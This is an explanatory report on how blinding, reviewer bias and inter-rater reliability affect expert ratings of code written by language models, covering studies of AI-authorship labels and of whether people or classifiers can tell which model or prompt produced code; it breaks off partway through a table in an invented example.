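# Blinding and Inter-Rater Reliability in Expert Review of Code Written by Language Models

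## How experts are used to judge generated code

In expert review of generated code, experienced programmers read code written by a language model and score its quality. Researchers use these scores to compare one model with another, a model with human authors, or two ways of instructing the same model. Cheaper methods include tests, which run a program and check its results, and static analysers, which inspect the source text without running it and count things like style violations and branches. Researchers use experts to judge what these methods measure poorly, especially how hard the code will be for other people to work on later.

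How far expert ratings can be trusted depends partly on what reviewers know and partly on how well they agree. A reviewer who knows that a machine wrote a function may mark it down for that reason, so researchers use blinding, which means not telling reviewers who or what wrote the code. Two reviewers may also score the same function differently, with one giving it a 2 and the other a 4. If this happens often, a small gap between two models' average scores may mean very little.

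### What tests and static analysers leave out

Tests no longer separate the strongest models well, because nearly all of them pass. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, notes that by September 2026 the leading system passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks from real projects. Passing is also weak evidence that the code is good, since project maintainers reject many patches that pass every test.

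In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether code written by agents is harder to build on than code written by humans. They removed the bodies of certain functions from real projects and had a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the tests of the original behaviour, so the agent and human versions behaved the same on those tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task on each version. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the follow-up succeeded less often on the agent's code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Several of the gaps are small, and each comparison used a single run per task, but the direction is fairly consistent.

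Patel and colleagues also examined 405 cases in which the follow-up worked on only one of the two versions, looking for features that predicted which one. Four standard measures of the starting code, including cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function), did not help. But the odds that the follow-up would work only on the human version were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. A careful reader might notice a swapped default value or a different error type, while a static measure such as a branch count would miss both. Agents did the follow-up work, so the result is at best indirect evidence about human maintainers.

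Static measures can also contradict one another on the same code. *SWE-CI* (2026) compares solutions by 20 models with human solutions, on problems that the models had solved. Fifteen of the models beat the human code on Pylint, which checks Python code for style and coding rules. But all 20 scored worse than the human code on the Maintainability Index, a formula that combines length, cyclomatic complexity and a count of operators and operands. *SWE-CI* interprets this as code that is clean on the surface and complex underneath. That may be right, but it assumes that the Index is the better guide, and Kadam cites work in which the Index and cyclomatic complexity, one of its components, moved in opposite directions. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), another review, finds that most evaluations of maintainability rely on static measures of this kind and that structural and long-term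 problems still need human assessment.

A language model can judge code instead of an expert at far lower cost, but someone has to check its judgments. Kadam reports one benchmark on which model scores for the readability of Python code had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02). In Kadam's own experiments, a model judge ranked code much as the human rater did (0.79). A researcher with a new set of programs cannot know which result to expect without collecting human ratings. Kadam therefore recommends that people review a sample to check the automated measures, including model judges.

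### Maintainability and design quality

The usual reference for maintainability is ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023), an international standard that divides software product quality into nine characteristics. It defines a product as maintainable to the extent that its "intended maintainers" can modify it effectively and efficiently (definition reproduced by the software-architecture site arc42). The standard places correctness under a separate characteristic, "functional suitability", so a program can have one without the other.

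ISO/IEC (2026), in a draft of the companion standard on measurement, breaks this down into five parts:

- modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others;
- reusability: developers can use the parts in other systems;
- analysability: people can diagnose faults, find what to change and foresee the consequences;
- modifiability: people can make a change without introducing defects;
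- testability: people can design and run a test that settles whether the code meets a requirement.

In plainer words, maintainability is how easily other developers can understand, change and test the code.

Whether code is maintainable depends on who its intended maintainers are. A dense numerical routine may be maintainable for the physicists who will look after it but nearly unreadable for a web developer. Reviewers who are not the intended maintainers must guess how those people would find the code, and if the experimenter does not name the maintainers, each reviewer may imagine different ones.

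The definition also concerns modifying code, which reviewers seldom do. The measures in the ISO/IEC draft include the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity stays under a chosen threshold and the time a modification took relative to the time expected. An expert rating differs from both. In a draft vocabulary for the same family of standards, ISO/IEC (2026) separates objective measurement methods, which apply numerical rules, from subjective ones, which involve human judgement. A maintainability rating is subjective in this sense, and the reviewer is usually also predicting how a change would go from reading the code, without making the change.

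Design quality is how well code is divided into parts and fits the system around it. It overlaps with modularity, but judging it requires more context. A function can be short, well named and easy to follow, yet duplicate a helper two folders away or read directly from a database that another component is supposed to control. A reviewer who sees only the function can judge its readability but has almost no way to detect these faults. Experiments on design quality therefore have to show reviewers a patch together with the surrounding project, or a whole repository, which makes each rating take longer.

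### The parts of a rating experiment

This report uses a hypothetical example with made-up numbers throughout. A team wants to know whether a model writes more maintainable code when the prompt implies that the code matters. The team gives the same model 60 programming tasks, each under two prompts. One prompt calls the program a throwaway script, and the other calls it a long-lived production service. Experts then score the maintainability of every program from 1 to 5. All the programs pass their tests, so correctness can be set aside.

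| Part | What it is | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A problem for which someone or something writes code | 60 programming problems |
| Condition | The variant of the experiment that produced the code | "Throwaway" prompt or "production" prompt |
| Item | One piece of code put before a reviewer | 120 programs, two for each task |
| Reviewer | A person who rates items | Experienced developers |
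| Scale | The scores available and what they mean | Maintainability, 1 (worst) to 5 (best) |
| Analysis | The step from scores to a conclusion | Production score minus throwaway score, averaged over tasks |

Experiments fill in these parts in quite different ways. For *ICAE-Bench* (2026), three graduate annotators scored 200 generated repositories on scales from 0 to 100, including one for design quality. *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025) asked developers how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel comfortable adding new features into this code". The rubric (the written criteria for scoring) in *Trace2Eval* (2026) has eleven dimensions, which experts weighted by importance, with code quality as a whole counting for 35%. It judges code against the user's needs because an open-ended request has many good solutions, and scoring them by similarity to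 a single reference solution would penalise most of them.

Kadam sampled 440 outputs, 110 from each of four models, spread over techniques and benchmarks. Kadam drew the sample before looking at any automated score, which removed the temptation to pick convenient items, and rated every output on a 1–5 scale with a written description of the levels. A second rater, an engineer who was not an author, scored 383 of the same outputs without seeing Kadam's ratings or the automated scores. This kind of blinding keeps one set of ratings from influencing another. A separate precaution is to hide the condition, such as whether an agent or a human wrote the code. In *VeeReview* (2026), two raters labelled 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), 13 from agents and 12 from humans, without being told which were which.

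Some tasks are harder than others and lead to messier code whatever the prompt, so the analysis pairs the two programs for each task and subtracts one score from the other before averaging. This removes the effect of task difficulty. If the same reviewer rates both programs, it also removes the effect of that reviewer's general severity. But if one reviewer rates all the throwaway programs and a harsher colleague rates all the production ones, the analysis would count the colleague's harshness as an effect of the prompt.

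### Bias and noise

Errors in ratings cause different problems depending on their pattern. Bias here means error that favours one condition, while noise means error that raises some ratings and lowers others without favouring any condition.

In the invented example, a simple model of one reviewer's score for one program is

score = true maintainability + bias for that condition + scatter.

Suppose that the production programs really are better by 0.2 points on average. Reviewers who can see the prompts expect a "production service" to be better, and unintentionally score those programs 0.3 points too high relative to the others. (The error could as easily be in the other direction, if reviewers were more lenient about messy code in a throwaway script.) Suppose also that the scatter is independent between scores and has a standard deviation of 1 point.

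The average difference will then centre on 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 if reviewers can see the prompts, and on 0.2 if the prompts are hidden and reviewers cannot guess them. Each difference within a task combines the scatter of two scores, so its variance is 2. Averaging over 60 tasks and *k* reviewers who each rate every program divides that variance by 60*k*, so the average difference has a standard deviation of √(2/(60*k*)). The table shows the range in which it would fall in about 95 of 100 repetitions with the same programs.

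| Reviewers | Prompts visible | Prompts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 to 0.86 | −0.16 to 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

In the "visible" column, adding reviewers narrows the ranges around the wrong number. Sixteen reviewers who can see the prompts will report an effect that looks precise but is more than twice the real one. A single blinded reviewer gives the right result on average, but any one experiment could easily come out at zero. The team needs both blinding to remove the bias and extra reviewers to reduce the scatter.

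This calculation is optimistic in a few respects. Extra reviewers narrow the estimate for these 60 programs per prompt, but if the prompt's effect varies a lot from task to task, only more tasks will show whether it holds for programming in general. Blinding removes only the bias that comes from knowing the condition. Production code may have longer comments, and reviewers may overrate long comments in general. Hiding the prompt would not correct this error, which would favour one condition. Long comments might also reveal the prompt and bring back the bias that blinding was meant to remove. Even errors that look balanced overall can favour one condition. *VeeReview* notes that symmetric error in an automated scorer adds noise, but the symmetry does not guarantee equal error on pull requests that look different.

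### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different reviewers' scores distinguish between the same items, relative to how much the reviewers disagree. Within-reviewer consistency is how closely one reviewer's scores for the same item match on two occasions. Several statistical coefficients measure agreement, but none can establish validity, which is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure.

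Static analysers show that a repeatable measure need not be valid. Pylint and Maintainability Index calculators each return the same score every time they are run on the same file with the same settings. But in *SWE-CI* they gave opposite results for most of the models, so they cannot both be valid measures of maintainability.

Human panels can fail in the same way. Suppose every reviewer in the invented example scored mostly by the amount of commenting. They would agree closely, and the production programs would probably score higher. The ratings would be precise and well blinded, but they would mostly measure commenting. Adding similar reviewers would not expose the mistake, because they would share it. The team could find it by comparing the scores with something outside the panel, such as how long developers take to make a set change to each program. Such tests are expensive, which is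 a large part of why researchers ask for ratings instead.

Poor reliability limits validity. If one reviewer's scores are mostly noise, they cannot closely track maintainability or any other quality, although the average of many such reviewers' scores might. But careful reviewers can also disagree because they have different maintainers in mind. One may picture the team that ordered the service maintaining it in production, while another pictures a newcomer opening the file in three years. Both could be right about the maintainer they imagine, but the average of their scores would not measure maintainability for any particular maintainer.

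## Whether knowing the source changes the rating

The argument for hiding the source of code from reviewers has three premises:

- Reviewers hold expectations about sources. Some may expect a language model to write wordy code, or one model to write better code than another.
- These expectations move scores, so the same code gets a different score under a different label.
- The movement differs between conditions, so it does not cancel when a researcher subtracts one condition's average from another's.

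The last premise is easy to overlook. For two conditions A and B,

measured difference = true difference + (shift for A − shift for B).

Whether blinding matters depends on what is being compared as well as on the reviewers. If reviewers take half a point off all code they believe a machine wrote, a comparison between a model and human authors will be wrong by half a point. A comparison between two models, both labelled only "AI", will be unaffected because the deductions cancel.

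Showing that reviewers' expectations affect their scores requires an experiment in which people rate identical code under different, randomly assigned labels. Surveys can show only that reviewers hold those expectations.

### What reviewers say about AI-written code

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. Each answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. 64.9% started with less trust in the AI pull requests, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI ones more. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 19.4% said they would block a person's pull request until someone resolved the doubt, and 43.9% said they would block an AI one.

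They did not reject AI-written work outright, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the survey, reports that their willingness to review depended on factors such as a limited scope, proper validation and a person who would take responsibility for the code afterwards.

These answers are good evidence that reviewers have expectations, but they cannot show that a label changes a rating, and Rahman and colleagues do not claim that they do. Because the survey named the comparison between human and AI authorship, some respondents may have given the contrast they thought the researchers wanted, and others may have drawn a distinction that would never occur to them while reading a patch. The human version of each question also came first, on the same page, which encourages people to answer the AI version relative to it.

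A more basic problem is that respondents probably had different code in mind for AI pull requests than for their colleagues' pull requests. Of the 158 who found AI pull requests harder to approve, 26.6% mentioned their size or volume. These respondents may distrust AI pull requests because of what is usually in them, and might rate one as highly as a colleague's if the code were the same.

People can also misreport what they looked at. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study of programmers reading pull requests. Every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

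### The same code under different labels

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, describe an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer either with or without AI. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average.

*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), a news report on the research, gives the average ratings behind this figure, which were 6.18 with AI and 6.80 without on an 11-point scale. The standardised difference (Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings) is −0.31. The researchers registered the experiment in advance and ran it within one large technology company.

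The 9% figure comes from ratings of the engineer, so it is not evidence that reviewers mark down AI-written code. The reviewers also rated the quality of the work, and the averages under the two labels were 7.02 and 6.90. If the label had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.265). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, extends roughly 0.21 points either side of the observed gap of 0.12, so the data do not show a real shift in the quality rating, but one of up to a third of a point remains possible.

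Ratings of the code and of the engineer's competence can reasonably differ. When the label mentioned AI, reviewers credited the engineer with only 35% to 40% of the work. If a tool did most of the work, good code is weaker evidence of the engineer's competence, though the code is no worse. Part of the lower competence rating may therefore reflect reasonable inference rather than prejudice. This inference is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because reviewers lowered women's competence ratings by 0.83 points for using AI and men's by 0.41, and differences in credit did not fully account for women's lower ratings.

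In an older experiment, Huang and colleagues (2020) recorded brain activity and eye movements while people reviewed pull requests that supposedly came from a man, a woman or a machine. According to Rahman and colleagues, the 37 student participants accepted the machine's pull requests slightly less often. The "machine" was an automated repair tool that predated language-model coding assistants, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

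Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test, which Rahman and colleagues also summarise. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision with either a human or an AI label, and found no statistically supported effect of the label. Developers did accept more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. However, the yes-or-no decision could have missed a small effect of the label, because a reviewer might think slightly less of a revision and still accept it. A 1–5 score might have detected that difference.

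Butler and colleagues collected graded ratings of the same four code snippets from each of 447 software engineers at Microsoft, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Three of the snippets contained planted bugs. For each engineer, the researchers randomly matched the snippets with four fictional authors, who differed in job title (Level 1 or Principal Engineer) and in whether they had used AI. The commit message, a short note that describes a change, included either the sentence "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code".

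The engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security, and then its author's competence. The AI label had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. Butler and colleagues estimated the effect on the competence rating at −0.034 on a standardised scale (95% interval −0.130 to +0.061), which they also express as *d* = −0.07. The penalty in the 1,026-engineer experiment would be about −0.28 on the standardised scale, well outside that interval.

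In an analysis without the fourth snippet, which a model really had written, the effect on ratings of the code itself was +0.019 (p = 0.734), which implies an interval of about −0.09 to +0.13. Any effect of the AI label on these engineers' ratings of the code was therefore probably small.

The same code scored 0.148 standard deviations higher when attributed to a principal engineer than when attributed to a junior one, and ratings of quality, readability and security all contributed to the difference. The author's competence rating was also higher, by 0.178. This is the clearest evidence here that information about the source can change how professionals rate code, although the information in this case was a person's rank.

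The two titles are several levels apart, so a smaller difference in rank would probably matter less. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis. An earlier experiment with university students found no effect of seniority on judgements of code quality. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals are more used than students to treating rank as a sign of expertise.

### Why the AI label lowered ratings of authors in only one company

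Neither of the two company experiments detected an effect of the AI label on ratings of the code. Their results differed on ratings of the author, and there are three main possible explanations.

The best-supported explanation is familiarity with AI. In the 1,026-engineer experiment, the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted the company's AI tool. Butler and colleagues give the effect as *d* = −0.46 among these reviewers and −0.02 among adopters. After a year, only 41% of the company's engineers had used the tool at all, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used AI to write code. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a similar finding outside programming, from an experiment in which 1,006 people assessed hypothetical job candidates. Participants who did not use AI were more likely to consider AI users lazy, and frequent users were less likely to.

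This is still only a comparison between groups, and engineers were not assigned to adopt the tool, so those who did may already have thought better of AI users. In thirteen experiments on other kinds of work, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who think well of technology also trusted AI users less, though the difference was smaller. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, most respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and experience with them was only weakly related to the gap in trust (ρ = −0.13). Familiarity probably explains much of the difference between the two companies, but it may not remove every effect of an AI label.

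The AI's role may also affect ratings. At Microsoft, the label described an assistant, and a human author remained responsible for the code. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the AI worked alone. This might explain why those two results differ, but not why the two company experiments do, because both described an engineer who had used AI. The direction of the effect is also unclear, since Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust someone who admits to using AI less than they trust an AI working alone. In experiments on generated code, the model is often the sole author, so the Microsoft results do not settle how knowing the source would affect those ratings.

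Finally, some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the label. Butler and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed it. They searched the optional written feedback and found that 28 of 238 responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about the other code. So some participants noticed the label, but there is little evidence of whether those who didn't mention AI had noticed it too.

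Inattention could hide an effect, because a label that affects only the reviewers who notice it has a smaller average effect when more of them miss it. By a rough calculation, reviewers would have to miss the label in more than half of the reviews for a penalty of 0.28 to shrink to 0.13, the edge of the interval. That seems possible for one sentence in a commit message, though the messages were short.

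Inattention also complicates the comparison with seniority. The job title appeared in a header that stayed on the screen, next to the author's name and photograph, so its position may explain part of its greater effect. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, uses a much more conspicuous AI label: a comment in the code itself that names a fictional AI tool and gives the time of generation and the prompt. The control version is the same human-written code without the comment. Asking a large group of professionals to rate code with and without such a label would show whether the Microsoft result depends on the label being easy to miss.

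### Labels that name a model or a prompt

None of these experiments compared labels naming different models or prompts, the information a researcher comparing models or prompts would need to hide. The Microsoft result therefore does not establish that such labels are harmless.

In a company where nearly everyone uses AI, a label saying that AI was used gives a reviewer almost no reason to expect better or worse code. A model's name can give a strong reason, because developers have opinions about which models are good, much as they have opinions about what a principal engineer can do. The name may therefore affect ratings more like a job title than like the AI label. This is conjecture, but if it is right, familiarity with AI could make the bias worse, because people who use these models every day are likely to have the firmest views about them.

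Seeing the prompts could also bias reviewers' ratings. In the invented example, reviewers who saw them might be too generous to the production code or too harsh on it. The team would not know which, so it could not correct for the bias afterwards.

Even a shift as modest as the one from job titles would matter. It would be about 0.15 points in that example, so the team would tend to find a difference of either 0.35 or 0.05, depending on the direction, instead of the true 0.2.

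Giving every item the same label preserves the differences between ratings only if the label shifts every rating equally, and the shift may depend on how good the item is. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to judge the logic of comments on news stories, including some comments that contained fallacies. Each person saw every comment under the same label, or with no label. Sound comments averaged 3.84 out of 5, and the labels made little difference to them. Flawed comments averaged 2.40 with no label but 3.35 under the label "written by human".

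The gap between sound and flawed comments was therefore about 1.4 points without a label, about 1.3 with an "AI" label, and only about 0.5 when participants believed that a person had written everything. The participants were members of the public judging arguments, so the results may not carry over to experts reading code. Still, they show that a label can hide a real difference even when every item has the same label.

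A team could test whether its source labels affect scores by randomly swapping the labels between programs and measuring how far the scores move. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.15 standard deviations, it would need about 700 independent ratings under each label, far more than most rating experiments collect. Hiding the labels takes much less work, but it is effective only if reviewers cannot work out the source from the code itself.

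## Whether reviewers can tell which model or condition wrote the code

Reviewers who aren't told who or what wrote a piece of code can still guess. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 patches written by models. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written a given patch, but people who read patches regularly may guess anyway.

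Reviewers could try to work out three different things, and each matters to a different kind of experiment:

- **Human or machine?** This matters when a researcher compares a model with human authors.
- **Which model?** This matters when a researcher compares models with one another.
- **Which prompt?** This matters when one model gets different instructions, as in the invented example.

Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others. For instance, reviewers who rate code from two models may realise that a machine wrote all of it but still be unable to tell the models apart.

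### How guesses turn into bias

Guesses bias a comparison only to the extent that they are right. Suppose that reviewers add *d* points to a score when they believe an item came from condition A rather than condition B. Let *h* be the share of A's items that they attribute to A, and *f* the share of B's items that they wrongly attribute to A. Their beliefs then raise A's average by *dh* and B's by *df*, so

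bias = *d* × (*h* − *f*).

If reviewers guess at random, *h* equals *f* and the bias is zero, although the guesses add a little scatter. If they are always right, the bias is *d*, the same as with visible labels. When the two conditions have equally many items, *h* − *f* equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the bias is half of *d* if reviewers are right 75% of the time. In the invented example, visible prompts added 0.3 points, so hidden prompts would add 0.15 if reviewers guessed them with 75% accuracy.

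This probably overstates the problem, because a reviewer who only suspects a source is likely to adjust the score less than one who has read a label. The formula also assumes that reviewers' guesses are unrelated to the code's quality, which is doubtful when the conditions are prompts.

### Human or machine

*Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. The researchers recruited 21 Python and 23 Java developers, all with three to five years of programming experience. Each developer read 20 functions and judged whether a human or ChatGPT had written them. Ten of the functions came from open-source projects and ten from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2023. The researchers had removed all comments. The functions were probably short, since those in the collection they came from averaged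 between 8 and 15 lines.

The developers did no better than chance, with an average accuracy of 50% in Python and 49.75% in Java. They took 58.86% of the ChatGPT functions for human work and 41.59% of the human functions for ChatGPT's, so they answered "human" nearly 59% of the time whoever the author was. In the formula, *h* is 0.411 and *f* is 0.416, so guesses like these would cause almost no bias. Treating all 880 answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because there were only 40 functions and a different 40 might have been easier.

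When Xu and colleagues asked developers for their reasons, they mentioned coding style 18 times, the logic of the code 15 times and intuition 5 times. Some thought that ChatGPT chose longer names, kept strictly to naming conventions and wrote functions that did simpler things. These ideas had some basis, since across the whole collection ChatGPT's function names averaged about 18 characters against 14 for human ones, and its functions were shorter and had fewer branches. But differences in averages are of limited use for judging a single function.

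Xu and colleagues' classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into groups) did far better than experienced developers on the same collection. With comments removed, it identified the source of 97% of Python functions and 96% of Java functions. The code therefore contained plenty of information about its source that the developers could not use.

Teachers have done better than chance at telling ChatGPT's code from students'. Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023), in *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, gave ten instructors and teaching assistants 32 solutions to programming assignments, 14 written by ChatGPT and 18 by students. They recognised 69% of the ChatGPT solutions and wrongly flagged 22% of the students'. (The paper gives overall accuracy as 69%, though these two rates imply about 74%.) The difference *h* − *f* is 0.47, so guesses this good would preserve almost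 half of the bias that visible labels cause.

However, many of the teachers' cues were marks of a beginner, such as spelling mistakes, inconsistent spacing and placeholder code left behind by the editor. Another cue was the use of methods that the course had not covered yet. In *Editrail* (2026), instructors describe AI-generated code as "too beautiful and concise" compared with students' code. These contrasts would mostly disappear if the human authors were experienced developers, as they usually are in experiments on maintainability.

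The teachers also varied widely around this average. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of ChatGPT solutions found with the share of accusations that were correct, ranged from 40% to 100%, and more experienced teachers scored higher. A panel that looks fairly well blinded on average may therefore include one or two members who can identify the source of nearly everything they read.

In both of these experiments, people were told to look for the author. Reviewers who are busy scoring code might never think about it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, had 28 participants, mostly students, find and fix bugs in three Java projects. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written the faulty code, but the researchers told only half of the participants. In interviews afterwards, people in the other half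 often said they had not realised this, even though they had Copilot available throughout the session. Their situation is closer to that of a reviewer in a blinded experiment. However, the study included no purely human-written code for comparison, so it cannot show how often people suspect that human code came from a model.

Reviewers who suspect that AI wrote the code may also have no way to find out whether they are right. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintainer of an open-source media player who closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The contributor replied that AI had supplied only autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the available evidence does not show who was right. Reviewers who never learn the answer can go on for a long time with a mistaken idea of what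 AI code looks like.

There seems to be no published test of this kind on code from the models of 2025 or 2026, or with reviewers who use such models every day. The April 2023 result may be out of date, since reviewers could now be better or worse at recognizing model-written code. Models have improved, which may have removed some of the old signs, but ChatGPT was only five months old at the time and developers have since read much more model output.

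Comments are another reason for caution. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares code that was probably AI-generated with matched human code. The two were similar on structural measures, but the AI code had more comments. Xu and colleagues may therefore have removed one of the most useful cues by removing comments. A rating experiment would normally leave them in, since they are part of what makes code maintainable.

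Spacing and indentation are only weak evidence of whether a model or a person wrote the code. In *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a simple classifier that saw only whitespace reached an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen machine-written item a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing all formatting differences lowered the main detector's score by only 3.5 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Running every item through an automatic formatter would therefore remove only a small part of the signal.

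### Which model

Classifiers can often identify which model wrote a program. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, had eight models write 32,000 C programs from 300 task templates. Their classifier distinguished the closely related GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy (chance is 50%), and identified the right model among five from different companies with 95.40% accuracy (chance is 20%). Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, extended the task to 20 models and reached 88.5% accuracy (chance is 5%).

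These results show that models leave consistent traces in their code, but not that reviewers can see them. The classifiers were trained on thousands of labeled programs written for the same families of tasks as the test programs, and a reviewer has nothing comparable to learn from. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, classifiers were close to perfect, while developers were at chance on the same kind of material.

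People also don't notice some of these traces. Few reviewers would work out who wrote a program by tracing its dataflow, meaning how values pass from one part of the program to another. Tihanyi and colleagues' classifiers remained accurate after a tool had stripped out comments and formatting (91%) or shortened the names (93%), which the researchers attribute to structure and dataflow. On a measure of dataflow similarity that runs from 0 to 1, pairs of GPT-4o programs had a median similarity of 0.46, while pairs of one GPT-4o program and one GPT-5 program had a median of 0.11.

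Even classifiers struggle outside the conditions they were trained on. *AICD Bench*, by Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), contains two million samples covering 77 models and nine programming languages. It tests detectors on languages and kinds of software absent from their training, and on code that people and models wrote together. Orel and colleagues conclude that detectors still perform far below what practical use requires. High accuracy on a fixed set of tasks is therefore more a measure of how much information the code contains about its origin than a prediction of how well anyone could identify the origin of an unfamiliar program.

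Reviewers may still be able to tell some models apart. Bisztray and colleagues consider it trivial to distinguish a small model from a GPT-4-class model, because their programs differ in length, complexity and whether they compile. In that case reviewers would be recognising the model partly by the quality of its code, which is what they are supposed to rate.

Reviewers might also learn to tell the models' code apart during the experiment. Someone who rates 100 programs from two models may start to notice two styles, say one with long explanatory comments and one without. If the first few programs in one style were poor, the reviewer may expect the next one to be poor as well, and this could affect the score even if the reviewer doesn't know either model's name. This is a conjecture, and neither Bisztray and colleagues nor Tihanyi and colleagues tested human readers.

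### Descriptions and commit messages

Reviewers of a patch often see the pull request's title and description and the message for each commit (a recorded set of changes), as well as the code. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, trained classifiers to identify which of five coding agents had written a pull request, using 33,580 examples. Ghaleb first removed the agents' names, links and signatures from the text. The table gives the F1 scores on a sample that limited the most common agents to 2,500 pull requests each.

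| What the classifier saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.825 |
| Commit messages | 0.771 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.890 |
| Added code | 0.589 |
| All the text, plus counts such as files changed and message length | 0.909 |
| All of the above, plus the added code | 0.907 |

The text alone was nearly as informative as everything together, and adding the code did not help. Ghaleb concludes that agents differ mainly in how they describe changes and that their code is inherently less distinctive.

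The second half of that conclusion is hard to reconcile with 95% accuracy on whole C and JavaScript programs. Ghaleb used general-purpose code encoders without training them for this task and gave them only the first 4,000 characters of added code, which may explain part of the difference. The material may also matter, because a patch has to fit a project's existing conventions, which leaves an agent fewer choices than a new program does. If so, reviewers in a rating experiment that uses complete new programs, like the invented one, have more clues to which model or condition wrote the code than reviewers of patches do.

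Many of the textual habits are easy to see. In 97% of Copilot's pull requests, the first commit was called "Initial plan". In 74% of Claude Code's, the commit messages had a summary line followed by a bulleted list, while the median Codex message was 35 characters long. A developer who uses one of these agents could recognise it from these habits without any training. An experimenter who wants ratings of code alone can leave this text out.

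The same pattern appears in detecting whether an agent or a human made a commit. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects and masked the agents' signatures. Their best detectors reached an AUC of 0.859, and one that used only the commit message did as well as one that used both the message and the code. With the code alone, AUC fell to 0.716. Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words in a typical project, against 10 for human messages.

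Much of the remaining ability to tell agent commits from human ones came from the size of the change. When Horikawa and colleagues compared agent and human commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the detector that read only the code was close to chance, at 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot. In a rating experiment, both conditions share the same task but the code usually differs in length, so reviewers could still use length as a clue.

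Only 33.2% of the commits flagged by the best detector in their study came from agents, mainly because agents made just 5.9% of all the commits. False alarms on the other commits therefore outnumbered correct detections, even though the false alarm rate was low. The 33.2% figure should not reassure researchers planning an experiment where agents wrote half of the items. If the detector's rates of detection and false alarm stayed the same, it would be right about 89% of the time when it flagged an item in that experiment, and its *h* − *f* would be about 0.43, close to that of the teachers.

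Horikawa and colleagues also tested gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model, without training it for the task. On a sample of 4,000 commits, it reached an AUC of about 0.80, similar to two of the trained detectors. Concealing the source therefore also matters when the reviewer is a language model.

These cues do not last. A detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits carried a standard template. A vocabulary-based detector trained without examples of Claude Code's output scored only 0.524 on it. Reviewers who have learned to recognise one tool may similarly struggle to recognise its next version.

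### Which prompt

No published experiment seems to have asked reviewers to guess which of two prompts produced a piece of code. Results on identifying which model wrote the code do not directly apply, because here one model writes everything and its general habits appear under both prompts. Reviewers could reliably tell the conditions apart only by differences that the prompts cause.

In the invented example, suppose that one task is to add up each customer's orders from a file. The two prompts might leave traces like these:

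| Feature | "Throwaway" program | "Production" program |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the prompt | A comment that reads "quick script" | A comment that reads "production-ready" |
| Other comments | Almost none | A description above every function |
| Logging | Prints the totals to the screen | Records each step, with the time and a severity level |
| Error handling | Stops at the first malformed line | Reports the malformed line and continues |
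| File layout | One short file | Separate files for settings, reading and calculation |

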